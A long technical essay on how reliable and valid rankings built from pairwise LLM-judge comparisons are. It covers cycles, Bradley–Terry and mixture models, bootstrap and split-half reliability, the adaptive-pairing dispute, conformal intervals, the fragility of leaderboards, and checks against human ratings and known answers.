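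In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the question was which summary was more coherent, cycles made up 0.8% of triples for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a 1.4% cycle rate means an average of 0.8 cycles per article. This makes it less alarming that 33–50% of articles had at least one cycle, a figure Gupta and Kumar stress. Mistral's worst article is more concerning, because about 30% of its triples were cycles, more than the 25% expected from coin flips.

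Rates were higher for long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Task type and judge size may both matter, since *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites earlier findings that intransitivity is more common with smaller models and subjective tasks.

Chawla and colleagues provide the best evidence that inconsistency can be more than noise. They asked seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, and comparing city populations and isotope half-lives. Each model saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all cases, tests found larger violations of strong transitivity than a single noisy ordering could produce, and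 the result held when the wording and order were fixed. More sampling therefore won't remove the inconsistency, though the results don't mean that cycles are common.

Mistakes about particular items can also cause violations. In the population task, DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver as one of the three largest of the 50 cities and sometimes as one of the smallest. Among triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall.

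People give intransitive answers too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people's violations of transitivity are concentrated among nearly equal options and that serious ones are rare once noise is taken into account. The paper's experiments tested whether the sizes of preferences are consistent. Six models put dollar values on flights, apartments and hotels, and no single set of values could reproduce their average answers. A judge can therefore have no cycles and still be inconsistent about how much better one option is than another, which matters if organisers plan to interpret differences between scores.

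### Why rankings depend on the baseline

If a judge's preferences are not transitive, a ranking based on one fixed opponent can change with the choice of opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots 20 times, using each chatbot once as the fixed opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on the exact rank of 61% of the chatbots on average. This is a strict test, since two nearly tied systems can easily swap places.

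The choice of baseline can also change the ranking when the judge is consistent on every prompt. Suppose system A is better at code and system B is better at poetry. A baseline that is very weak at poetry and average at code loses to both systems on poetry but only to A on code, so A ranks higher. If the baseline is instead very weak at code and average at poetry, B ranks higher.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline had a large effect with newer judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings' Kendall correlation with human votes ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. For 22 systems, these correlations correspond to about 78 and 48 misordered pairs out of 231. Cycles may not be the cause, because o3's comparisons were so lopsided.

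The ranking from Xu and colleagues' round robin agreed better with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena than the ranking from AlpacaEval's fixed baseline did, both with and without a correction for answer length.

| Kendall correlation with human ranking | Fixed baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| No length correction | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Length correction | 82.1% | 86.3% |

The corresponding Spearman correlations rose from 81.4% to 85.4% and from 95.0% to 96.4%. Of the 190 pairs of chatbots, the round robin put five more in the right order without the length correction and four more with it. With the fixed baseline, the length correction put 18 more pairs in the right order, partly because the human ranking was also adjusted for style. The round robin used ten times as many comparisons, so some of its gain may come from more data.

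### Using several opponents and reporting the win table

Comparing each system with several opponents makes its score less dependent on any one of them. A round robin does this most thoroughly, while SWIM needs fewer comparisons. But if the judge's preferences form cycles, the scores still depend on which opponents are in the pool. Suppose the organisers add an exact copy of B to the three papers in the 10–5 cycle and run another round robin. A now has two opponents that it usually beats, so it finishes about 58 Elo points ahead of C, even though the judge still prefers C to A by two to one.

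Publishing the win table with the scores would let readers see any cycles. This is easy for 20 systems, but the table for 7,158 papers is almost empty. For a large pool, the organisers could instead report the share of complete triples that are cycles and check the papers near the cutoff. If three papers in a cycle are competing for one place, their scores give no good reason to choose one over the others, so a human should decide.

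Algorithms that repair cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible seem to add little. Gupta and Kumar ranked eight summarisation systems this way and compared the results with human ratings. The method ordered one more pair correctly than Bradley–Terry with one of the four judges, one fewer with another, and the same number with the other two.

### Scoring each quality separately

If cycles come from weighing several qualities at once, the organisers could run separate tournaments for novelty, rigour and clarity. In the example from *TAME*, each quality on its own gives a consistent order. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that cycles between language models are widespread when comparisons combine accuracy with measures such as speed and output length. However, it searched many combinations of measures and counted an exam subject as having a cycle if any combination produced one. The result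 therefore shows that cycles are easy to create, but not that a typical choice of measures creates them.

Three tournaments need three times as many comparisons, and the organisers still have to decide how much weight to give each quality. A weighted average can't produce a cycle, but the weights may determine the winner.

Judges can also be less consistent on narrower questions. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asking about four qualities separately made judges more sensitive to the order of the summaries in seven of eight settings when they had to pick a winner. Letting judges analyse the summaries first and answer "equal" reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%, but they then picked the same winner in both orders for only 9–29% of pairs, and most of the other pairs were ties.

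### Models that allow cycles

Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models. In each comparison, the judge acts as if it first picks one of several orderings at random and then compares the items using that ordering's strengths. The chance that i beats j is:

P(i beats j) = Σ πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) σ(θik − θjk)]

Here πk is the probability of picking ordering k, θik is item i's strength in that ordering, and αk is the chance that the judge guesses. If the judge is equally likely to pick A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B and follows each without error, the model reproduces the 10–5 cycle exactly, because A ranks above B in two of the three orderings, B above C in two, and C above A in two.

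To test the model, the team hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their results. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the traffic dilemmas and half-lives. In simulations, it reliably recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like separate orderings and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings are real.

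The model needs far more data than a single scale does. The study behind it compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items many times, which would be impossible for the conference pool. The model also produces several orderings, while the organisers need a single ranking for a shortlist. They would have to choose one ordering or average them, and in the 10–5 example, averaging gives all three papers the same score again.

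## Measuring how reliable the scores are

Even when a single scale describes a judge's preferences well, the scores come from a limited number of verdicts, so a second tournament with the same judge and papers would give somewhat different scores. Standard errors estimate how much one paper's score, or the gap between two papers' scores, would vary between such tournaments. Reliability coefficients summarise how repeatable the scores are across the whole pool, but neither they nor standard errors measure accuracy.

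### Standard errors for three papers

In the running example, the judge compared each pair among papers A, B and C 15 times, and the fitted scores put A 120 Elo points ahead of B. The precision of that estimate depends on how much information the verdicts provide. A comparison with a predicted win rate of 2/3 provides 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222 units of information, so the 15 direct comparisons of A and B provide 3.33.

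The comparisons with C add indirect evidence about A's lead over B. The A-C comparisons provide 15 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.40 units, and the B-C comparisons provide 3.33. An estimate that goes through C contains the errors of both steps, so its variance is 1/2.40 + 1/3.33 = 0.717. This adds 1/0.717 = 1.40 units, for a total of 4.73. The standard error is 1/√4.73 = 0.46 in log-odds, or 80 Elo points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −36 to 277 points. This includes zero, so the 45 comparisons do not establish whether A is better than B. A's lead over C is 241 points with a standard error of 86, so the interval for that lead excludes zero. If the win rates stayed the same, about 76 comparisons would narrow the interval for A and B enough to exclude zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 120 points would require about 155.

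Leaderboards usually print one margin of error per item, which can mislead anyone comparing two items. With C fixed at zero, A's standard error is 86 and B's is 80. Combining them as if they were independent gives 117 for the gap between A and B, but the correct figure is 80, because both scores are measured relative to C and share the error in its position. Organisers should use their software to calculate the standard error of the difference.

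### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the data, which is convenient when the fit includes order terms, ties or several judges:

1. Draw 45 verdicts at random from the original 45, putting each one back before the next draw. Some verdicts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the model to the resampled verdicts and record the gap between A and B.
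3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the recorded gaps as the standard error, and the middle 95% of them as the interval.

In a sparse tournament, each bootstrap fit needs a penalty on extreme strengths even if the original fit did not. A paper with 26 wins and two losses has a finite estimated strength, but about 14% of resamples leave out both losses, and in those the estimate is infinite.

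Resampling verdicts one at a time also assumes that they are independent. If the judge compared a pair in both orders, or several times in the same order, those verdicts should be resampled as a group.

### Comparisons that share a prompt

The same rule matters more for chatbots. In a round robin of 20 chatbots on 805 prompts, each chatbot writes one answer per prompt, and the judge compares it with the other 19 chatbots' answers. An unusually good answer wins most of its comparisons, so the 19 results are far from independent evidence about the chatbot.

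We can calculate the size of the effect if we assume that the chatbots are equally good overall and the judge ranks the answers to each prompt consistently. An answer then has a 1/3 chance of beating two given rivals, because it has to be the best of three. If the results were independent, the chance would be 1/4. Any two of the answer's results therefore have a correlation of 1/3. With 19 opponents, the variance of a chatbot's win rate is 1 + 18 × 1/3 = 7 times what it would be if the results were independent. The win rate's standard error is about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.4, or roughly 7 Elo points instead of 3.

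Resampling prompts fixes this. Each bootstrap run draws 805 prompts with replacement and includes every comparison made on each one. This changes little on the Arena, where most prompts get a single vote, but it matters on any benchmark that reuses a fixed set of prompts.

### Scale separation reliability

A pool of 7,158 papers has 7,158 standard errors, so researchers often summarise them as scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variance in the scores that is not measurement error:

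reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Fitted scores vary because the items differ and because each score contains error, so subtracting MSE from SD² gives an estimate of the variance of the true scores.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) reports a trial in which 28 judges compared 357 school design portfolios. The fitted scores had a standard deviation of almost 3, and the typical standard error was 0.67. The reliability was therefore (9 − 0.45)/9 = 0.95.

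For the three papers in the running example, the variance is 0.480 and the MSE is 0.074, which gives a reliability coefficient of 0.85. The coefficient can be this high even though the tournament failed to separate A from B, because it describes the whole pool and much of it comes from the distance between A and C. The standard errors have to be measured relative to the pool's average. Measuring them relative to C would give 0.68 from the same verdicts.

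The conference pool shows the same contrast on a larger scale. If true strengths have a standard deviation of 1 and each paper has 28 random opponents, the typical standard error is 0.44 and the expected reliability is 0.84. Even so, more than 2,000 papers would lie within two standard errors of the cutoff for a 716-paper shortlist.

### Split-half reliability

Split-half reliability is a more direct measure. Researchers randomly divide the judgments into two halves, fit scores to each half and correlate the two sets of scores. They usually repeat this 100 or 1,000 times and report the mean or median correlation.

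With human judges, researchers usually split the judges into two groups and correlate the scores from each group. *Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that splitting the items instead would break up the pairs that connect them. Splitting the judges also shows whether a different group would reach similar scores. The correlation may be slightly too high because the two halves are not completely independent. The software takes all earlier judgments into account when it chooses pairs.

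Each half has only half the data, which makes the correlation too low as an estimate for the full tournament. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects this:

corrected reliability = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the halves. If the true variance is V and the error variance in each half is E, then ρ = V/(V + E). Scores from all the data have an error variance of E/2, so their reliability is V/(V + E/2), which equals 2ρ/(1 + ρ). In the conference pool, each half would have 14 comparisons per paper. The expected correlation between halves is 0.72, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.84 for the full data, the same as the scale separation reliability.

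The two measures agree less closely in real data. Kinnear and colleagues recalculated both for 101 sets of human comparisons and found a median scale separation reliability of 0.91 and a median split-half reliability of 0.79, which the correction would raise to 0.88. In the 64 sets without adaptive pairing, the two measures had a correlation of 0.86, but they differed greatly in some cases. One study with nine novice judges had a scale separation reliability of 0.76 and a split-half reliability of 0.26, which the correction raises only to 0.41.

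The usual threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.7, but Kinnear and colleagues recommend 0.8 for scale separation reliability. When scale separation reliability for one half of the judges exceeded 0.8, the scores from the two halves correlated above 0.7 in 32 of 35 datasets. A value of 0.8 therefore suggests, but does not guarantee, that a second group of the same number of judges would produce similar scores.

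### How many comparisons each item needs

Published advice on how many comparisons to collect uses two different counts, the total number of comparisons divided by the number of items and the number of times each item appears. The second is twice the first, because every comparison involves two items. Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten comparisons per item using the first count, which gives each item 20 appearances. At one point they mix up the two counts and tell researchers to multiply the number of items by 20 to get 20 appearances each, which would give 40.

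The earlier meta-analysis of 49 educational assessments counts the number of comparisons each item appears in. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022), which simulated tournaments with 20 to 100 items, does the same. The table gives all the advice in the same unit.

| Goal | Appearances per item | Total comparisons for 7,158 papers |
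|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 0.70 (earlier meta-analysis) | 10–14 | 36,000–50,000 |
| Reliability of at least 0.80 (Kinnear and colleagues) | 20 | 72,000 |
| Reliability of 0.90 (earlier meta-analysis) | 26–37 | 93,000–132,000 |
| An accurate estimate of reliability (Crompvoets and colleagues) | 41 | 147,000 |

The last row has a different purpose from the others. A tournament may reach a given reliability well before its organisers can estimate that reliability accurately.

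These numbers may not hold for a new pool. In the 64 non-adaptive datasets, appearances per item explained only 28% of the variation in scale separation reliability. Much of the rest probably depends on how far apart the items are, as the information formula shows. The next table gives the approximate number of random comparisons per item for pools with different spreads of true strength.

| Standard deviation of strengths | For 0.70 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
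|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 71 | 160 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 22 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 8 | 19 |

A wide spread of scores can mean that the items differ or that the judges agree closely about them. Disagreement among judges narrows the spread. Three of the datasets Kinnear and colleagues collected had reliabilities below 0.8 despite more than 100 appearances per item. The judges in those three were members of the public tasting coffee, ice cream and pizza, and their preferences differ.

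The organisers can't know the spread in advance, but they could judge a few hundred papers first to estimate it and then set the budget. If they later drop the weakest half of the pool and rerun the tournament on the rest, the spread will shrink and the same number of comparisons will give lower reliability, even though the judge is no worse.

### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Early studies of adaptive pairing in schools reported very high reliabilities. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays. The portfolio trial that reached 0.95 also used adaptive pairing. It began with four Swiss rounds, then matched portfolios by estimated strength.

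In 2015 Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could inflate the reliability coefficient. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) report values above 0.8 even when verdicts are random and the true reliability is zero. Alastair Pollitt, who developed the adaptive method, objected that the simulations did not represent real assessments.

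Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this with 150 real essays, the same ones whose stretched scores Hamilton and Tawn later reanalysed. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97. When they used a round robin on some of the essays to measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched, the figure fell to 0.82. Non-adaptive pairing gave 0.70. In the final analysis, the last two figures were 0.84 and 0.72.

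The corrected adaptive figure is still higher than the non-adaptive one, with about the same number of comparisons per essay, so adaptive pairing may have had a real advantage. But different examiners judged the two sets, and the non-adaptive scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

Other data also suggest that adaptive pairing inflates reliability. Hamilton and Tawn note that the adaptive comparisons alone produced a higher reliability than all the comparisons combined, although the combined set had about twice as much data per essay. Kinnear and colleagues found that, among datasets with fewer than 52 appearances per item, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

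### Why luck looks like reliability

If a judge picks winners at random, adaptive pairing soon matches the papers that won early with each other, so few later comparisons can correct their lead over the papers that lost.

For example, suppose four papers are compared only in a chain, W with X, X with Y, and Y with Z, and by chance the earlier paper in each pair wins three of four comparisons. Each score gap is ln 3 = 1.10, so the model puts W 3.30 ahead of Z, or 573 Elo points, and gives W a 96% chance of beating Z, although the two were never compared. Random pairing would probably have matched W with Z or papers close to it, and those chance results would have pulled the two scores back together.

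The stretched scale makes the errors look small. In the essay study, the adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 4.65, so a reliability of 0.97 implies an MSE of about 0.65. With the standard deviation of 1.52 from the combined data, the same MSE would give a reliability of only 0.72. This figure is probably too low, because stretching the scale also enlarges the standard errors, but it shows how strongly the coefficient depends on the estimated spread.

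Splitting the judgments from one adaptive tournament into halves doesn't solve the problem. The results in one half helped to choose the pairs in the other, and both halves share the same separation between lucky and unlucky papers. A second tournament, paired independently from the start, is a fairer test.

### The developers' reply

Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, found the problem in its own data. According to Kimbell, two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays, and each ranking had a reliability of about 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. Part of that gap may be because the teams applied different standards. In two earlier mathematics studies with the same algorithm, separate rankings had correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so the inflation was not equally serious in every study.

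Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch simulated tournaments for the developers, with 100 items and up to 40 rounds. They found that inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. With very consistent judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing. They recommended pairing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart in estimated strength, compared with the original algorithm's target of 0.67. They also set a minimum number of rounds for trusting the coefficient, which was 15 for a gap of 1.5 and 12 for a gap of 2.5.

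Kimbell put this solution to Bramley in 2020. Bramley accepted that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds should remove the inflation if strengths had a standard deviation of about 1.9, which he thought realistic. But he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using.

The information formula suggests that the adaptive scheme keeps little of its advantage. One comparison at a gap of 1.5 provides 0.149 units of information, while random pairs from a pool with a standard deviation of 1.9 provide 0.125 on average. The adaptive scheme therefore gains at most about a fifth, if its estimates are accurate. A comparison at a gap of 2.5 provides 0.070 units, less than the average random pair.

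Commercial platforms still differ on whether to use adaptive schemes. Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking, the largest comparative-judgement platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. RM Education bought the Digital Assess algorithm, adopted the recommendations and sells it as RM Compare. In *Adaptivity*, the company says that most RM Compare sessions reach very high confidence in about 10 to 12 rounds, and it gives an example with a reliability of 0.86 after 12. Under the developers' rule, 12 rounds are enough only with the widest gap.

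### Rerunning the tournament with a coin-flipping judge

Organisers who pair adaptively can measure the inflation in their own tournament without any further calls to the judge:

1. Keep the same number of papers, pairing code, number of rounds and penalty.
2. Replace every verdict with a coin toss, and let the code choose later pairs from those results.
3. Fit the scores and calculate the reliability.
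4. Repeat this about 100 times and take the average.

With random pairing, the average coefficient should be close to zero, because the fitted scores vary only as much as their standard errors predict. If the average is 0.6 with adaptive pairing, the coefficient can reach 0.6 even when the judge has no information.

Subtracting 0.6 from the real result would overcorrect, because the inflation shrinks when papers really differ. The organisers can get a better estimate from a second simulation, in which they assign each paper a known strength, generate verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model and run the same pairing code. They adjust the spread of the known strengths until the simulated scores are as spread out as the real ones. The squared correlation between the known and fitted strengths then estimates the true reliability. Crompvoets and colleagues use this squared correlation as their benchmark.

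The organisers could also check the scores against real verdicts by running a round robin like the one in the essay study. Comparing every pair among 20 papers takes only 190 comparisons, and the results would show whether the gaps between the papers are as large as the adaptive tournament implied.

### Repeated calls to an AI judge

Researchers interpret high reliability in human studies as agreement between people, since different judges contribute to every score. With a single AI judge, high reliability may show only that the judge is consistent, because repeated calls use the same weights and have the same biases. For example, if the judge always prefers the longer paper, both measures of reliability will be close to 1, and the coin-flip control will not reveal a problem with the pairing.

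Repeated calls on the same pair can also make standard errors too small. Some feature of the pair, such as a shared method that one paper explains badly, may shift the verdict away from what the papers' overall strengths predict, and every call on that pair repeats the shift. If this gives any two verdicts on the pair a correlation of r, m calls provide only as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, the 15 calls per pair in the running example are equivalent to about four independent calls, and the standard error of A's lead over B rises from 80 points to about 156. New opponents are usually a better use of the budget than more calls on old pairs.

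The split-half method is more informative if the halves contain different judges. With eight models, the organisers could split them into two groups of four in each of the 35 possible ways and correlate the two groups' scores. Models from the same family should go in the same half, or a habit they share would count as agreement between the halves. The method would still miss a preference common to all eight. If the organisers can afford only one model, they can use a different prompt wording in each half, which at least tests whether the scores depend on the wording.

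A conventional margin of error can describe the sampling of prompts well enough but leave out the choice of judge, which can change a win rate far more. In an example Kargi and Salinas give from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0%, plus or minus 2 points, with one judge. With another, it had 49.1%, plus or minus 2.5, and dropped from second place to eighth.

Pooling judges can also make scale separation reliability too high when the judges follow different underlying rankings, according to simulations cited by Crompvoets and colleagues. Organisers who combine several AI judges should therefore report the correlation between groups of judges as well as the pooled coefficient.

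### Intervals calibrated against human ratings

Kargi and Salinas address the gap between AI and human judgment by measuring how wrong the judge has been on other chatbots. Their method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set the width of a new interval. It requires a set of chatbots with both a human-based rating and a judge-based one:

1. For each of these chatbots, take the absolute difference between the two ratings.
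2. Divide it by the bootstrap standard error of the judge-based rating.
3. Sort the results. For a 90% interval with n chatbots, take the value in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. Rate the new chatbot with the judge. The interval is that rating plus or minus q times its bootstrap standard error.

With 27 chatbots, step 3 picks the 26th smallest value. If q is 3.7 and the new chatbot's score has a standard error of 10 points, the interval extends 37 points either side of that score. A bootstrap interval alone would extend only about 16 points either side, because resampling the same judge's verdicts repeats the judge's biases in every sample.

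They tested this with eight judges on 55 chatbots, using 27 chatbots to set q and the other 28 to check the intervals, over five random splits. When they fitted ratings to the judges' wins and losses, the median 90% interval was between 132 and 261 points wide, depending on the judge. Soft fits cut the median width to between 74 and 143 points, and these narrower intervals still contained the human-based rating 92–96% of the time.

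Even the best of these intervals is too wide to rank the leading chatbots, which were 7 points apart on the Arena in late November 2026. A developer can still use it to judge whether a new model belongs near the top or in the middle of the table, without collecting any human votes on that model.

The guarantee requires the new chatbot to be like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. A new model family, a different mix of prompts or the passage of time can break that condition. The 90% coverage is also an average over chatbots, so coverage could be lower for the strongest, which are often the ones people care about. The target is the human leaderboard, which reflects any biases of the people who voted.

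For papers, the organisers could use the same steps with reviewers' ratings in place of human votes, after putting both sets of scores on one scale. They would need a random sample of reviewed papers, and the intervals would probably be wide because reviewers disagree so much.

### Rankings that change when a few votes are dropped

Standard errors describe random variation. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most and refits the ratings. They report only changes that the refit confirms, but the search can miss smaller sets. The method takes less than three minutes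 on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

The table shows how many removals were enough to change the top-ranked model.

| Leaderboard | Source of verdicts | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
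| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Neither people nor AI judges produced consistently more fragile rankings. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

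Upsets have the most influence on scores because they differ most from the rating model's predictions, but even an upset moves a score very little. Suppose a chatbot has 5,000 comparisons that carry 0.2 units of information each, or 1,000 in total. Removing a loss that had a 10% probability under the fitted model raises the chatbot's estimated strength by about 0.9/1,000, or 0.16 Elo points, compared with a standard error of about 5.5 points. If two votes can change the leader, the top two chatbots are effectively tied, and an ordinary confidence interval for the gap between their scores would show that too.

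The test is more informative when a lead looks statistically secure. In the same example, overturning a lead of two standard errors would take about 70 well-chosen removals, or 1.4% of the chatbot's comparisons. With a hundred times as much data, the share falls to 0.14%, because the standard error shrinks faster than the influence of a fixed share of votes. Huang and colleagues found that removing a small share of votes displaced some models that had been sole leaders even after allowing for bootstrap intervals. A tiny percentage on a very large leaderboard is therefore less worrying than it looks, but it still means a small group of unusual voters could decide the order.

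They suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also has far fewer votes and only six models, and either could raise the percentage. Wide gaps between scores also make rankings more robust. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 21 AI judges, whose scores spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points. The ranking stayed stable when the researchers removed matches at random, though this is a less demanding test than removing the most influential matches.

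A single verdict matters far more in the conference pool, where each paper has about 28 verdicts. Removing one loss to an evenly matched opponent would raise a paper's score by almost 20 Elo points. Near the shortlist cut, where scores are close together, that is enough to move the paper up more than 100 places. The organisers could run the search on the papers just above and below the cut, and ask a person to check the few verdicts that decide which side of the cut each paper falls on.

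## Checking the scores against outside evidence and direct scoring

Reliable scores may not be valid, meaning they may not track what the organisers want to know, such as which papers are better. More verdicts from the same judge can't show whether they do, so the organisers need outside evidence, such as known correct answers, reviewers' ratings or later citations. They should also check whether the tournament works better than direct scoring, which can take as little as one call per paper.

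### Why reliable scores can still be wrong

Noise limits how well two measures can agree. If their errors are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outside measure)

With 28 comparisons per paper, the conference tournament has an expected reliability of 0.84. Huang and Zhou estimate that a paper's average rating at ICLR 2025, from about four reviewers, has a reliability of 0.66. Even if the judge and the reviewers were measuring exactly the same thing, their scores would therefore correlate at only about 0.75.

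Low correlations can also result from the choice of human raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, and making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the two panels were probably rewarding different things. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the raters.

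Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, found that LLM judges were repeatable but only moderately valid. They had 12 open-weight models compare 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. When they repeated the comparisons three times, verdicts changed on at most 7.75% of pairs. But the best judge's scores, from Llama 70B, correlated at only 0.48 with scores fitted to crowdworkers' votes on the same pairs. Each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons, so noise in the human scores probably explains only part of the disagreement.

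Agreement on single pairs can also make a poor judge look better than it is. Two models, Olmo2 7B and Mistral 22B, matched the crowdworkers on roughly 40% of pairs, yet their fitted scores were almost unrelated to the human scores. Both tended to choose the second argument, which the crowdworkers chose about 40% of the time. The best judge scored 0.49 on the agreement measure that Ocampo and colleagues used, but random guessing scored 0.29.

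### Ranking models by accuracy without the answers

Questions with known answers provide the clearest outside evidence. Remeli and Hardt ranked between 10 and 27 language models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. For pairwise comparison, the judge saw two answers to a question and chose the one it was more confident in. For direct scoring, the same judge marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge did not have the answer key for either task.

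With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the Bradley–Terry ranking ordered 6–9% of model pairs differently from the accuracy ranking on four benchmarks (26 of 351 pairs on GSM8K). Spearman correlations between the two rankings were above 0.9. The researchers had kept only models at least one percentage point apart in accuracy, which makes the task easier. But when they put 14 closer models back into the GSM8K test, Kendall's correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

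The table compares the two formats for all five judges, using Kendall correlations with the accuracy ranking.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Mean of five benchmarks: comparing / direct | SimpleQA: comparing / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.24 / 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
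| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.60 / 0.03 | 0.16 / −0.48 |

Pairwise comparison had little or no advantage over direct scoring with the more capable judges. With gpt-oss-20b, comparison had the higher average only because of SimpleQA, and direct scoring ranked the models slightly better on the other four benchmarks. Comparison also took about two to five times as many calls. The strongest evidence for comparison comes from Phi-4, whose direct scores were almost useless overall but whose comparisons still gave a reasonable ranking.

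### When the judge can't answer the questions

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate than any of the 11 models it ranked. Its comparisons put 11 of the 55 pairs of models in the wrong order (20%), while its direct scores misordered 21 (38.2%).

A judge can do this without knowing the answers if it picks the better model's answer slightly more than half the time. Each pair of models was compared on about 180 questions on average. With that many questions, a judge that picks the better model's answer 55% of the time would give that model a majority about 91% of the time.

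Part of the gap may come from how the study handled unanswered questions. The Claude models declined to answer 36–62% of the questions. Remeli and Hardt measured accuracy only on attempted questions and removed comparisons in which either model had declined, but the direct judge had to identify non-answers itself. Phi-4 marked 77% of them as incorrect, which lowered the ranking of models that declined more often and produced the negative correlation.

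Pairwise comparison did better than direct scoring for three of the four weak judges. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, which marked 91.3% of attempted answers as correct. But it marked 7.6–21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models as incorrect, compared with 1.2–2.2% from the three most accurate. Remeli and Hardt attribute this to errors that happened to line up with accuracy. Gemma may instead have recognised some of the worst answers and accepted almost everything else, which would make its marks far too generous but still good enough for ranking.

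### When correctness can't decide the comparison

In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong. A ranking fitted to these pairs alone still had an average Kendall correlation of 0.68 with accuracy, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. Pairs with exactly one correct answer were more useful. Using only those pairs reduced the share of misordered models from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH.

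Echo was one cue that influenced the judge. A model echoes when it continues past its final answer, repeating itself or inventing further questions. On BBH, GPT-4o never did this, while the very small Qwen3 0.6B did it in 97.8% of its answers. Echo therefore helped the judge identify weak models even when both answers in a pair were correct.

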